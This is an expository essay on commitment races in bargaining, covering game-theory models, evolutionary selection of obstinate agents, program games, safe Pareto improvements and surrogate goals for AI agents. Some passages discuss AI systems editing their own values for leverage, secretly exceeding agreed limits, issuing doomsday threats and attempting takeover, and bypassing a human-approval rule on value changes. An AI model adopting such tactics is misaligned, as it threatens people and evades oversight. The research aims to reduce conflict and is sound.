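| Value of *x* units | Each concedes, per month | Share of the sum lost to delay |
|---|---|---|
| √*x* | 19% | 21% |
| *x* | 7.5% | 40% |
| *x*² | 2.3% | 69% |

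Risk aversion again reduces the damage when both agents are risk-averse, but makes an agent easy to exploit when the other is not. If a square-root agent meets a risk-neutral one, and each is obstinate with probability 1%, the square-root agent gives in immediately 94% of the time. An agent content with 3 would also give in immediately, since it has nothing to gain by waiting. An agent that needed 6 would never accept 3, so it would be an obstinate type that others could imitate.

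### From bargainers to software

In Abreu and Gul's model, software doesn't lose a smaller share to delay just because it can negotiate in seconds. If both agents' discount rates double, they concede twice as fast, but they also lose twice as much from each hour of waiting. Two identical agents that each demand 0.7 lose 40% whether the contest lasts a year or a minute. A difference in patience does matter, because a system that loses almost nothing by waiting has a large advantage over a person with a deadline.

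Copies of a system share a reputation, so each has a reason to hold out longer than its own bargain justifies. Developers may also have a reason to cultivate a reputation for obstinacy. In the example with demands of 0.7, two systems each expect 0.3 if each is thought to have a 1% chance of being obstinate. If one raises that chance to 10% for itself, it expects 0.66. The other then benefits only if it overtakes its rival, because if it just catches up, both expect 0.3 again.

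If agents could read each other's code, a maximiser could not pass for a dogmatist. Two maximisers would recognise each other and avoid a war of attrition, but a maximiser that met a real dogmatist would give in at once. Developers would therefore have a stronger reason to build real dogmatists. Agents that can read code may also be able to make their commitments depend on what they find, which these models leave out.

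Ellingsen and Miettinen's results are more worrying for software that can easily bind itself, while its operator retains some chance of reversing the commitment. In the model, both sides then try to take everything. If each operator independently reversed one commitment in ten, the chance of a clash would be 81%. Under the model's assumptions, operators would do more good by keeping commitments easy to reverse, or by ensuring that their agents never accept very small shares and so don't reward extreme demands.

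Bargains among many agents add a further problem. Caruana and Einav found that with three or more players, the order of moves can affect the outcome no matter how often the players can revise their plans. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* considers parties that declare, before each vote, that they will reject any share below some threshold, where the declarations bind only with some probability. If a deal needs everyone's consent, there is always an equilibrium in which the parties waste some of the gains, and with many parties every equilibrium may be wasteful. If any majority short of unanimity is enough, every equilibrium is efficient. A rule that let most of the agents settle without the most stubborn one could therefore remove much of the reason to be stubborn.

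All these predictions also assume that the agents share an accurate picture of the game. Suppose each of two agents believes that it has the better reputation and that the other thinks it is obstinate with probability 10%. Each then expects the other to concede at once 90% of the time, but neither does. Two AI systems from different developers could easily start with such mismatched beliefs, and they might wait much longer than the equilibrium predicts.

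## Which kinds of agent does selection favour?

In Abreu and Gul's model, maximisers waste value by imitating obstinate bargainers, but the model does not explain why any obstinate bargainers exist. They might exist because they succeed and successful agents leave more copies, whether through inheritance, imitation or a developer who keeps the best-scoring version of a system. Under such selection, agents that weigh only consequences might take over, die out or persist alongside other kinds.

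### The base example as a population

In a hypothetical large population, some agents are dogmatists that always demand 7. The rest are yielders, which take the 3 that a dogmatist leaves and split evenly with each other. Agents meet at random and can see each other's type. If a share *s* of the agents are dogmatists, a dogmatist gets 7(1 − *s*) on average and a yielder gets 5 − 2*s*.

When 10% of agents are dogmatists, their average payoff is 6.3 and the yielders' is 4.8, so the dogmatists' share grows. At 60%, dogmatists average 2.8 and yielders 3.8, so the dogmatists' share shrinks. At 40%, both types average 4.2 and neither drives out the other. The 40% share and the 4.2 payoff match the mixed equilibrium of the race.

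Kokotajlo's consequentialist gives way as a yielder does, but it would also commit to 7 against anyone it expected to give way. The table adds such consequentialists, along with refusers that insist on 5. Two consequentialists race to commit against each other and average 4.2.

| Payoff to | against a dogmatist | against a yielder | against a consequentialist | against a refuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
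| **Dogmatist** | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| **Yielder** | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| **Consequentialist** | 3 | 7 | 4.2 | 5 |
| **Refuser** | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Consequentialists never do worse than yielders and sometimes do better, so yielders are replaced by consequentialists. This raises the share of dogmatists, which settles at 48% instead of 40%. Everyone then gets an average payoff of 3.6, and 28% of meetings end in a clash.

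Refusers can spread from small numbers, but only in some populations. Among consequentialists, a rare refuser has an average payoff of 5, while the consequentialists average 4.2. This fits Kokotajlo's claim that agents tend to move away from consequentialism. But a rare dogmatist gets 7 and spreads faster. Once dogmatists make up 48% of the population, a new refuser averages 2.6 and dies out. If refusers pass 2/7 of the population first, a new dogmatist gets less than the refusers do. Which type becomes established can therefore depend on which arrives first.

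### Insisting on exactly half

Greedy agents in these populations can demand only one amount. If agents could demand any amount, the mix of 40% dogmatists and 60% yielders would not last, because a newcomer that demanded 9 would average 5.4 and spread. *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) studies the case where any demand is allowed. Obstinate agents each have a fixed demand, while sophisticated agents recognise an opponent's strategy and adapt to it. When the size of the sum is certain, selection favours obstinate agents that insist on at least half, and every bargain ends in an equal split.

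Flexible agents can survive in this model only if there are enough rigid ones. *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* (Dawid and Dermietzel, 2004) explains that Ellingsen's stable populations are those in which more than half the agents insist on an equal split and the rest adapt. A newcomer that demands all 10 gets 10 from each adapter and nothing from each insister, so it averages less than 5 only if insisters are in the majority.

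Nothing keeps insisters in the majority, though. Insisters and adapters both get 5, so their shares of the population can drift, and adapters do better whenever someone makes an unusual demand. Dawid and Dermietzel simulated 100 agents that copied successful strategies over 50,000 periods, with a 1% chance of switching to a random strategy each time they updated. The equal split soon became established and lasted when there were no adapters, but it repeatedly collapsed when they were included. Nearly halfway through one run, when adapters were common, a few agents appeared that demanded everything. They spread until both adapters and insisters had vanished, and then almost every bargain failed. The equal split took almost 10,000 periods to return.

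The way agents copied one another also made a large difference. In one set-up, agents that copied the best performer among five randomly chosen agents averaged the equivalent of 3.0 out of 10, while those that copied the best in the whole population averaged 4.6. Dawid and Dermietzel attribute the higher average to shorter periods of disagreement after each collapse. One can therefore infer little about a particular learning process from a finding that some population is stable until someone has modelled how that process selects agents.

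When the sum to be divided is uncertain, selection favours flexible agents, and their spread then lets greedy agents spread again. Suppose the sum is equally likely to be 6 or 10. Two agents that always demand 5 average 2.5 each, because their demands are incompatible when the sum is 6. An agent that sees the sum and adapts gets 1 or 5 against such an opponent, averaging 3, so adapters spread. Adapters average 4 with each other, but an agent that always demands 5.5 can get it from every adapter. Ellingsen found the same pattern in sufficiently noisy environments, where sophisticated agents coexist with greedy, obstinate ones and some bargains fail. In an earlier version of the paper, Ellingsen attributed this to flexibility attracting greed.

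### The price of thinking

Adapting takes more thought than following a fixed rule, so the model in Abreu and Sethi's *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining* (2003) deducts an amount from rational players' payoffs. They found that, however small the deduction, a population can be stable only if it includes some players who follow fixed rules. This is one possible explanation of where Abreu and Gul's obstinate types come from.

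If adapters lose 0.1 per bargain in Ellingsen's equal-split population, they net 4.9 while insisters still get 5, so adapters gradually disappear. This small loss removes the drift that made the equal split fragile, but it does not make agents fair. In the population of dogmatists and yielders, taking the same amount from yielders raises the share of dogmatists from 40% to 42%.

Abreu and Sethi's condition is also compatible with stable outcomes ranging from immediate agreement to the loss of the whole surplus, according to the working-paper version, *Evolutionary Stability in a Reputational Model of Bargaining*. Fixed-rule players are most common near those extremes, probably because adapting gains an agent little when everyone already agrees or almost nothing is left to save.

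The comparison changes if agents face many kinds of problem. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton found that penalising complexity favours a fixed action in a single game. Across several games, an agent with fixed actions needs a separate setting for each. When the penalty for those settings was large enough, the simulated populations converged on agents that maximised a utility function, though one that gave weight to the other side's success. A general-purpose AI system seems closer to the case with several games, because it has to reason about unfamiliar tasks anyway.

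### Preferences that work as commitments

An agent can maximise consistently and still care about something other than its own material success. Economists model this by letting agents act on their preferences while their material payoffs determine how many copies they leave. DiGiovanni and colleagues discuss a game in which two players choose actions *a*₁ and *a*₂, and player 1's material payoff is

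*a*₁(*κa*₂ + *m* − *a*₁).

Player 2's payoff has the same form. The number *κ* is negative if each player's action harms the other and positive if it helps. With *κ* = −1 and *m* = 12, the players could be two firms that produce the same good at no cost and sell it at a price of 12 minus their total output.

Two firms that care only about their own profit produce 4 each and earn 16 each. Suppose one of them also counts each unit of its rival's profit as a loss of one-third of a unit, and the rival knows this. The spiteful firm now produces 4.8 and earns about 17.3, while the rival cuts back to 3.6 and earns about 13.0. Spite raises the first firm's profit because the rival produces less, so spiteful firms spread. When every firm is spiteful, each produces 4.5 and earns 13.5, down from 16. Selection has then caused the same kind of loss as a commitment race, even though no firm chose to race.

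If players can differ only in how much weight they give each other's payoff, the stable weight is *κ*/(2 − *κ*), which is −1/3 for the two firms. When *κ* = 1/2, each player's action helps the other and the stable weight is +1/3, so selection favours altruists, which earn 67.5 each instead of 64.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel generalised this argument in *What to Maximize if You Must* (2007), showing that in a wide variety of games, selection does not eliminate dispositions that make agents depart from maximising their material payoff. A companion paper, *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007), applies the approach to overconfidence and to concern for others' payoffs. The agents in both papers still choose the best available outcome according to their own goals, so the results show that selection can favour consequentialists with distorted goals, not that it favours agents with rules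 over consequentialists.

### The advantage of being seen

All of this depends on the other side knowing what an agent wants. If the rival firm cannot detect spite, it keeps producing 4. The spiteful firm then produces about 4.7 and earns 15.6, slightly less than the 16 it would earn without spite. Likewise, an agent that always demands 7 gets nothing if everyone else demands 5 because they cannot tell what it will demand before making their own demands.

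*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) proved a general version of this limit. When agents cannot see each other's preferences, any stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with the original material payoffs, so distorted preferences give no strategic advantage. These conclusions mostly hold when preferences are very slightly visible. The exception is that some inefficient outcomes, where another outcome would be better for every agent, are stable when preferences are hidden but may become unstable with even the slightest visibility.

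Full visibility does not simply favour tough agents either. Dekel and colleagues found that when agents can have any preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. Among the spiteful firms, for example, a new type could produce 4.5 against ordinary spiteful firms, earning 13.5, but only 3 against its own kind, earning 18. It would therefore take over. DiGiovanni and colleagues object that such a type has to recognise its own kind and behave in two different ways, so a penalty for complexity could keep it out.

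Bargaining rules also affect whether toughness survives. In *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, Poulsen (2003) found that toughness can persist in a two-stage version of the Nash demand game, where agents may waste almost the whole surplus. In the ultimatum game, selection eliminates toughness unless the proposer can directly observe the responder's commitment to reject low offers. If the commitment is hidden, the responder loses money by rejecting low offers and doesn't get better ones.

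### Emotions and trust

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank developed the idea that human emotions may be commitments that other people can see. Someone who gets angry at an unfair offer may refuse it, and someone who would feel guilty about cheating may keep a promise when nobody is watching. Both give up an immediate gain, but if others can recognise their dispositions beforehand, they make fairer offers to the first person and trust the second. Frank stressed signs that are hard to fake, such as facial expressions, because people would not trust signs of a conscience that anyone could imitate.

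Cheats can survive even if people can detect them, because detection takes effort. In the earlier loan example, a lender gains 1 from an honest borrower and loses 4 to a cheat. If a perfect check costs 0.2, checking is worthwhile only when more than 5% of borrowers are cheats. Below that level lenders stop checking, and cheats, who keep all 10 units, multiply until checking is worthwhile again.

Visibly following rules may have a similar effect on trust. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, ran five studies on how people regard those who judge moral dilemmas by rules or by consequences. In a typical dilemma, killing one person would save several. Participants rated people who rejected the killing as more moral and trustworthy, preferred them as partners and trusted them more in games with money. The researchers suggested that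 rule-like moral intuitions might have evolved because they helped people attract partners.

The experiments are good evidence that expressing such judgments can attract trust, but they are not observations of evolution. They also concern rules against harming others. A person who never breaks a promise and one who never accepts less than 7 both follow rules, but only the first is an attractive partner. If yielders could avoid dogmatists, they would get 5 from each other while the dogmatists clashed among themselves.

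*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) shows that even when agents can choose their partners, selfish agents can get stuck in an inefficient equilibrium, which puts them at a disadvantage. But agents that maximise the total payoff do not win in every game either, nor do agents that combine their own payoff and the total in any fixed proportion.

### An AI that edits its own values

An AI system might acquire useful preferences without selection. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality*, argue that an artificial general intelligence might change its own utility function to bargain better if it expected the change to serve its present goals. Usually, the system must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its utility function at least in part.

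Keeping its old goals and merely acting as if it had new ones won't work for the system when others respond to the goals themselves. In one of the paper's examples, two agents must split $100 or get nothing. If one visibly changes its goals so that getting less than $80 would be an enormous loss to it, the other will probably accept the remaining $20. If both make the change, they get nothing. If the agents in a population could choose between adopting this preference and yielding, the population would settle at 60% with the preference. By the same calculation as before, 36% of bargains would fail and each agent would average $32, instead of the $50 from an even split.

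The power to edit values also weakens reputation. An agent that has broken its word can win back trust by visibly giving itself a dislike of lying, so it loses less by cheating. Others may also suspect that it has hidden a way to restore its old goals. Miller and colleagues expect many systems to put effort into proving that their changes are real.

A series of goal changes that each seem worthwhile can leave an agent opposing its original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a system that wants only paperclips and allies itself with one that wants only thumbtacks. To build trust, both adopt a goal that values the two equally. They then meet a powerful system that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree, and the first system now opposes paperclips.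 It could have prevented this by refusing any later change that its original goal would reject, but its ally might then have trusted it less.

Extreme competition could make starting values almost irrelevant. The preprint *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes many systems that share the same technology and compete for the resources they need to survive. If giving more weight to influencing others always brings in more resources, and any small disadvantage is fatal, the survivors will have given up nearly all their original aims. They could avoid this by agreeing to limit this weight, but each could secretly exceed the limit in dealings with a single neighbour. The conclusion follows from harsh assumptions, and a system with no serious rivals would have little reason to change its values.

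### Evolution, training and design

Training can reward different things from evolution because a developer chooses the score. For example, a developer could score agents relative to their opponents, which Clifton worries could select for spite. An agent scored on its own payoff minus its opponent's would learn to refuse the 3 left by a dogmatist, as described earlier. It would also learn to commit against an agent that waits, because committing scores +4 and waiting scores 0. Training would therefore produce only dogmatists, which clash every time, whereas selection on the agents' own payoffs would have stopped at 40% dogmatists.

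Whether selection favours spite also depends on the size of the comparison group. Suppose a developer ranks agents by how far each one's total exceeds the average of all the others. If an agent refuses the 3 left by a dogmatist, it loses 3 and the dogmatist loses 7. In a group of three, this lowers the others' average by 3.5, so spite improves the agent's standing. In a group of four, it lowers the average by only 2.3, so spite no longer helps. These calculations show how a scoring rule could select for spite, but not how often real training does so.

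Developers also choose whom an agent meets. If an agent faces copies of itself in a fraction *r* of its bargains and yielders in the rest, a rare dogmatist averages 7(1 − *r*), which is below 5 when *r* exceeds 2/7. If the score is the agent's own payoff, training against copies could therefore keep demands for 7 from spreading. It offers no such protection if the developer then deploys the agent mainly among other developers' systems.

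The visibility of an agent's disposition may also change between training and use. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that agents know each other's utility functions, arguing that they could learn them through repeated dealings, but acknowledge that agents often have reasons to send false signals. A visible disposition gives no advantage to a system that trains in single bargains with strangers, but it might help one that faces the same opponents repeatedly or lets them inspect its code.

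A designer can look ahead instead of copying whatever succeeded last time, and could foresee that a population of dogmatists would waste most of what they bargained over. But each designer controls only its own system. In the base example, a designer does better to build a dogmatist whenever it expects fewer than 40% of the other systems to be dogmatists and the rest to yield. If several designers expect this at once, and their systems cannot change after release, those systems will clash.

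## Can conditional commitments make clashes rarer or cheaper?

Designers who cannot change their systems after release can still let them adapt by using conditional commitments, whose content depends on what the other agents have committed to. An early study of bargaining tactics, *An Essay on Bargaining*, described a player who commits himself to a conditional choice. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the first formal treatment to a 1971 book by Howard. In that treatment, one player at a time could make its action depend on the other's.

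### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. Moshe Tennenholtz applied this idea in 2004 to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In his solution, as described in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023), each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two such programs cooperate, and neither player gains by switching to a different program, because the other player's program would then defect.

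A similar program could end the race in the base example. It waits if the other program is identical and commits to 7 otherwise. Two copies get 5 each. An agent that submits any other program faces a demand for 7 and gets at most 3.

In 2010, Adam Kalai and his co-authors proved the commitment folk theorem. It applies when players can make their commitments depend on one another's and can also act on a shared random signal, such as a coin toss. Any outcome they can reach is then an equilibrium of some set of commitments, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure alone. In the base example, an agent can secure 3 by waiting, so the theorem covers 7 and 3, 3 and 7, and everything in between, including an even split. It also covers wasteful outcomes, such as 3.5 each.

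With so many equilibria, the agents may not settle on the same one. Suppose A writes a program that gives it 6 on average, by tossing a coin between an even split and 7 for itself, and B writes one that favours B in the same way. Each program punishes unfamiliar code by committing to 7, so both agents get nothing. Either program would have been part of an efficient equilibrium if the other agent had written a matching one. Programs that require identical code are also fragile, because two agents that both want an even split could clash if one program contains an extra blank line. Later researchers have designed more tolerant programs, but these do not determine which division the agents should aim for.

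The agents could try to agree on a division beforehand and jointly bind themselves to it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, explain that even this may fail, because each agent compares the proposal with what it expects to get without an agreement. If A and B each expect to get 6, no division of 10 satisfies both. Each also has a reason to claim that it expects 6, whatever it believes.

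*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants schedule a meeting. Each assistant's employer gets 3 from a meeting in their own favourite slot, 1 from a meeting in the other employer's favourite or in a third slot, and nothing if the assistants name different slots. One program an assistant could submit insists on its own employer's favourite slot unless the other program always demands the other employer's favourite, in which case it gives in. An assistant that expects to face this program does best to submit one that always demands its own employer's favourite. If both assistants reason this way, there is no meeting, even though each program can read the other's code.

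An assistant can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by always accepting the other's slot. If the other assistant runs either a program that gives in or one that never does, insisting on its own slot yields more than 1 on average when the chance of meeting the program that gives in is above one-third.

### Disclosing secrets on conditions

Conditional commitments help more with fights that start because one side knows something the other doesn't. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 10, and a war would do damage worth 1 to each of them. The second country's army is either weak, with a 20% chance of winning, or strong, with a 60% chance, and the first country doesn't know which. The first country makes one offer, and a refusal means war. If weak, the second country would accept 1, but if strong, it would need 5.

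An offer of 5 always brings peace and leaves the first country with 5. An offer of 1 leaves it with 9 if its opponent is weak, but only 3 on average if its opponent is strong and fights. The low offer is therefore better if the chance that the opponent is weak is above one-third. The first country then fights every strong opponent, although a division of 4 and 6 would leave both sides better off than war.

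The strong country could invite inspectors to see its army, but in Di Giovanni and Clifton's version of the story, the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences, which the first country could attack by surprise. Di Giovanni and Clifton show that war can then happen even though the strong country is able to prove its strength.

Di Giovanni and Clifton's remedy is a commitment device that discloses information only to a counterpart whose own device is bound to the agreed plan. Here the plan would include a fair division and no surprise attack. If the counterpart's device is different, the first device reveals nothing and punishes the counterpart. They prove a folk theorem for such devices. Any reachable outcome can be an equilibrium if each side, knowing its own secrets, expects at least as much as it could get while the others punished it. An earlier theorem by Françoise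 Forges also required that nobody could gain by lying about their secrets, a requirement that verified disclosure removes.

Di Giovanni and Clifton describe these abilities as an ideal that present systems do not have. Clifton suggests that advanced systems might approach it by letting copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what the bargain requires. Even then, the two countries would have to choose among the divisions that both prefer to war, and these divisions give the strong country anything from 5 to 7.

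### Making a clash less costly

If agents cannot reliably avoid clashes, they may still be able to limit the damage. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) studies players who hand a game over to representatives and can jointly change the representatives' instructions. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A change to the instructions is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves every player at least as well off, however the representatives would have played. The players need not agree on what is fair or who would have won.

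In the base example, A and B might agree that if both commit to 7, an arbitrator will cancel the demands and give them 2 each. Each then gets 2 more than before when they clash, and the same as before otherwise. If each still commits with probability 2/5, they clash 16% of the time, so each agent's expected payoff rises from 4.2 to 4.2 + 0.16 × 2 = 4.52.

Agents that know about the arbitrator may bargain differently. Committing is now worth 7(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, where *p* is the chance that the other side commits, and waiting is still worth 5 − 2*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 2/3. The agents then clash 44% of the time and each expects only 3.67, less than without an arbitrator. The table repeats the calculation for other fallback payments.

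| A clash pays each | Each expects if they bargain as before | Each commits if they react | They clash if they react | Each expects if they react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 40% | 16% | 4.2 |
| 1 | 4.36 | 50% | 25% | 4 |
| 2 | 4.52 | 67% | 44% | 3.67 |
| 3 | 4.68 | 100% | 100% | 3 |

A more generous fallback helps agents more if they ignore it when bargaining, but hurts them more if they respond to it. Insurers call this problem moral hazard, where people who are insured against a loss take less care to avoid it. To benefit from the fallback, the agents therefore have to bargain as if they would still lose everything in a clash.

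### Keeping the old incentives

Oesterheld and Conitzer's players solve this by giving their representatives a game with the same structure as the original but better results. The players assume that the representatives never choose an option that is worse for them whatever the others do, and that the representatives play two games the same way if the games differ only in action labels and payoff scale.

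The players would have to prove to each other that their representatives follow the altered instructions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, point out that this takes detailed insight into how a representative makes decisions. They propose token games, which the players can play themselves, without representatives. Each player writes down a move, and both reveal their moves at the same time. The moves have no effect of their own, but the players have promised to take particular actions in the real game for each combination of moves. Anyone can check afterwards whether they did.

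Their later paper applies this to a version of Chicken in which each driver gets −9 in a crash. If one dares and the other swerves, they get 5 and 1, and if both swerve, they get 3 each. A driver can also concede completely, which gives the other 8 and itself nothing. Neither would choose this on its own, since swerving is always better for it, but 8 is more than their combined payoff from any other outcome, so they can agree to use that option and share the payoff. The token game moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so each driver now gets −2 in a crash, a lone swerver gets 3, and two swervers get 4 each. This halves both what a driver loses by daring when the other dares and what it gains by daring when the other swerves, so neither has a reason to dare more often.

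This method cannot improve the base example. Every outcome except a clash already uses all 10 units, so the payoffs of 3, 5 and 7 cannot change. A game with the same proportions must then also keep the clash payoff of 0. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that token games worked considerably more often when players could pay each other, but payments would not help here either.

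They have a more unusual method for such cases. A and B again write down their moves. If both write "commit", they split the 10 peacefully, then hand all of it to an outsider who bought the right to it in advance. A and B still get nothing from a clash, so their incentives are the same as before. An outsider who expects a clash 16% of the time would pay up to 1.6 for this right. If A and B share that sum equally, each expects 4.2 + 0.8 = 5, as much as if both had waited.

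The outsider profits from clashes, so it must have no way to influence the bargain. The agents must not commit to anything else before the sale, because they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. They should also not learn the price until they have played, since they could infer from it how likely the outsider thinks a clash is. The method works only for stakes that the agents can hand over, such as money or computing power, which probably excludes a government's survival.

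### Renegotiating after a clash

A self-interested agent might not accept a fallback, because it may worry that others will push it harder if they know it will accept 2 after a clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues study this problem in program games. Their agents don't know which programs the others will submit, and each chooses the program that looks best given its beliefs, which may be wrong.

A renegotiation program contains an ordinary bargaining program, called its default. The renegotiation program checks whether the other side has submitted a renegotiation program too. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do. If they would clash, it looks for an outcome that both sides prefer to the clash, and plays its part in that outcome if the other program proposes the same one. Otherwise it follows its default.

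The Center on Long-Term Risk, in a research agenda of April 2026, illustrates this with two AI systems negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs keep these demands, but when the demands clash, each system tries to take over without using a doomsday device. Both prefer this fight to the original threat being carried out.

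DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that using some renegotiation program never lowers an agent's expected payoff if the agent is certain that nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate. That is, if renegotiation fails, the others must treat the program exactly as they would have treated its default.

The agents still have to agree on which improvement to accept. If a clash gives both agents 0, A might propose 6 for itself and 4 for B, while B proposes the reverse. In the paper's solution, each program lists a set of acceptable outcomes that depends on the other program, and both take an efficient outcome from the overlap. If we also assume that others won't punish an agent for adding certain modest outcomes to its list, each agent is guaranteed at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. That payoff is 1 in the scheduling example and 3 in the base example.

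The outcomes an agent adds give the other side no more than it would get from its own worst efficient deal. The argument that A can safely offer B a fallback of 3, because B could have had 3 by giving way, depends on B's demand staying fixed, as the last row of the table above shows. With that fallback, B gets 7 by committing if A waits and 3 if A commits, while waiting gets it 5 or 3, so it loses nothing by always committing. If A reasons the same way, both commit and each gets 3.

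The guarantee also shrinks as the possible demands grow. If either agent could demand all 10, an efficient outcome could leave the other with nothing, so a guarantee of the worst efficient payoff would be worthless.

### Which demands count as unchanged?

The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two ways an agent might reassure others that a fallback has not made it greedier. The agent could make the same demands it would have made if the other side had declined to take part in the scheme, or the same demands it would have made if it had known, before setting them, that the other side would decline.

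An agent can pass the first test but fail the second. Suppose it demands 60% whether or not its counterpart joins, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the counterpart would not join. Its demand doesn't respond to the counterpart's decision, but the prospect of a fallback has already raised that demand. The agenda leaves open which test counterparts would insist on. DiGiovanni and colleagues' agents choose their programs independently, so those programs automatically pass the first test. The base example suggests that much of the damage could come from failing the second.

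The theorem also assumes that agents submit their programs simultaneously and can verify how each program would have responded to programs it never faced. The agenda reports unpublished work in which the main argument did not seem to need simultaneous moves, but this still needs a precise check. It also describes a flaw in the published algorithm, which offers the fallback to any agent that uses the same general kind of program, so a counterpart has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Offering the fallback only to agents that don't renegotiate this way appears to fix the flaw, though nobody has yet confirmed this formally.

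### Deflecting threats

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that draws threats away from what an agent's owner cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob's business leaves a local market. Bob has delegated the decision to an AI agent and instructs it to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same to carry out and is just as likely to work, but if the agent refuses and she follows through, Bob suffers no harm.

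Suppose A demands 7 out of 10 and threatens to inflict a loss of 20 if B's agent refuses, and the agent refuses 10% of the time. B's owner expects 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 20 = 0.7. With a surrogate goal, the owner expects 2.7, because a carried-out threat no longer harms the owner, and A's prospects are unchanged. The bargain still fails 10% of the time, and each time it does, the two sides lose the 10 units they could have divided.

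A also needs a reason to threaten the surrogate goal. If B's agent treats both threats alike, A may keep threatening the original goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate than about its original goal. A must also believe that the agent has the surrogate goal, since threatening a faked goal would be useless.

The order of decisions also matters here. If B's owner adopts a surrogate goal and then personally decides how often the agent should refuse, the owner loses little from each refusal and will be tempted to make the agent refuse more often. A can foresee this and will prefer to threaten something the owner still cares about. The agenda argues that the agent with the surrogate goal should make the bargaining decisions, because it cares about the threats, and that surrogate goals may work only if they are adopted before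 any other bargaining commitment.

That gives B's owner a reason to hurry, as in a commitment race, but acting early leaves A no worse off. If B's owner acts too late, A may already have bound itself irrevocably to the original threat and be unable to switch to the harmless one.

### A delay before commitments bind

Another proposal, a protocol called Boomerang, would change the rules for committing. Agents would publish their commitments through a shared system, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, which would record the time of each. A commitment would become binding only after a fixed delay. During the delay, each agent would submit a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. Only the agent whose commitment came later could make its decision depend on the other agent's.

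Suppose A publishes a demand for 7, and a second later, before A's message arrives, B does the same. They would clash without the delay, but the delay lets B seal the decision "withdraw if A does not" and A keep its demand, so A gets 7 and B gets 3. If both agents commit as soon as they can and each is equally likely to be first, they never clash and each gets 5 on average.

Much of the protocol exists to stop new races from starting during the delay. Agents may not end the delay early, since each would otherwise rush to do so. They also may not reveal their sealed decisions, because an agent could use proof that it will never withdraw to pressure the other to give way. To enforce this secrecy, anyone who learns a sealed decision can cancel the commitment.

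The original race remains, but the protocol aims to confine it to the first moments, when agents commit with almost no thought, and to make everything afterwards calm. An agent with a slightly faster connection could get 7 every time, and nothing stops it from demanding 9 if it expects the other to accept 1. Another rule lets the first agent withdraw in exchange for a later offer from the second, so they can replace a hasty outcome with one that both prefer.

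B might also refuse to withdraw, hoping to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Agents could evade the protocol by committing elsewhere, or by giving a sealed decision to a trusted intermediary and publicly announcing its contents. The rules work only if nearly everyone uses the system and if commitments made outside it are harder to believe, and no such system exists yet.

The agenda explains why an agent might not simply promise to withdraw its demand if it conflicts with another. Others who know it will withdraw may "exploit this by making high demands", so the agent keeps its unconditional commitment. Boomerang tries to avoid this by letting only the later agent make such a promise. Clifton suggests a series of conditional commitments, in which agents whose demands clash move to a second round of bargaining, then to a third if necessary. Each round gives them another chance to agree,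 but agents that expect more rounds have less reason to make moderate demands in the first.

### Would a superintelligence solve the problem?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* claimed that a sufficiently intelligent system could find a complete remedy, not just partial ones. A few days before reporting the possible flaw in this argument, its author had already become less certain of it because it assumed that both parties could think clearly about what to commit to.

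The Center on Long-Term Risk also expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but does not consider this overwhelmingly likely. It worries mainly about what happens before the systems, or the people in charge of them, have thought the matter through. In its example, two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, and each needs some time to verify what the other has done. If both bind their successors within that time, the successors inherit incompatible demands, however intelligent those successors are.

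A race makes it more likely that both AIs will commit before either can verify the other's commitment. Suppose verification takes an hour, and each AI commits at a random moment during the same 100 hours. They will commit within an hour of each other only about 2% of the time. If each tries to be first and commits in the opening hour, they will always commit within an hour of each other.

A sensible precaution can also accidentally prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. In the agenda's example, developers forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could have avoided this by allowing an exception for surrogate goals when no human is available. The agenda also warns that safeguards against hasty commitments might delay commitments that would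 have made a fallback possible.

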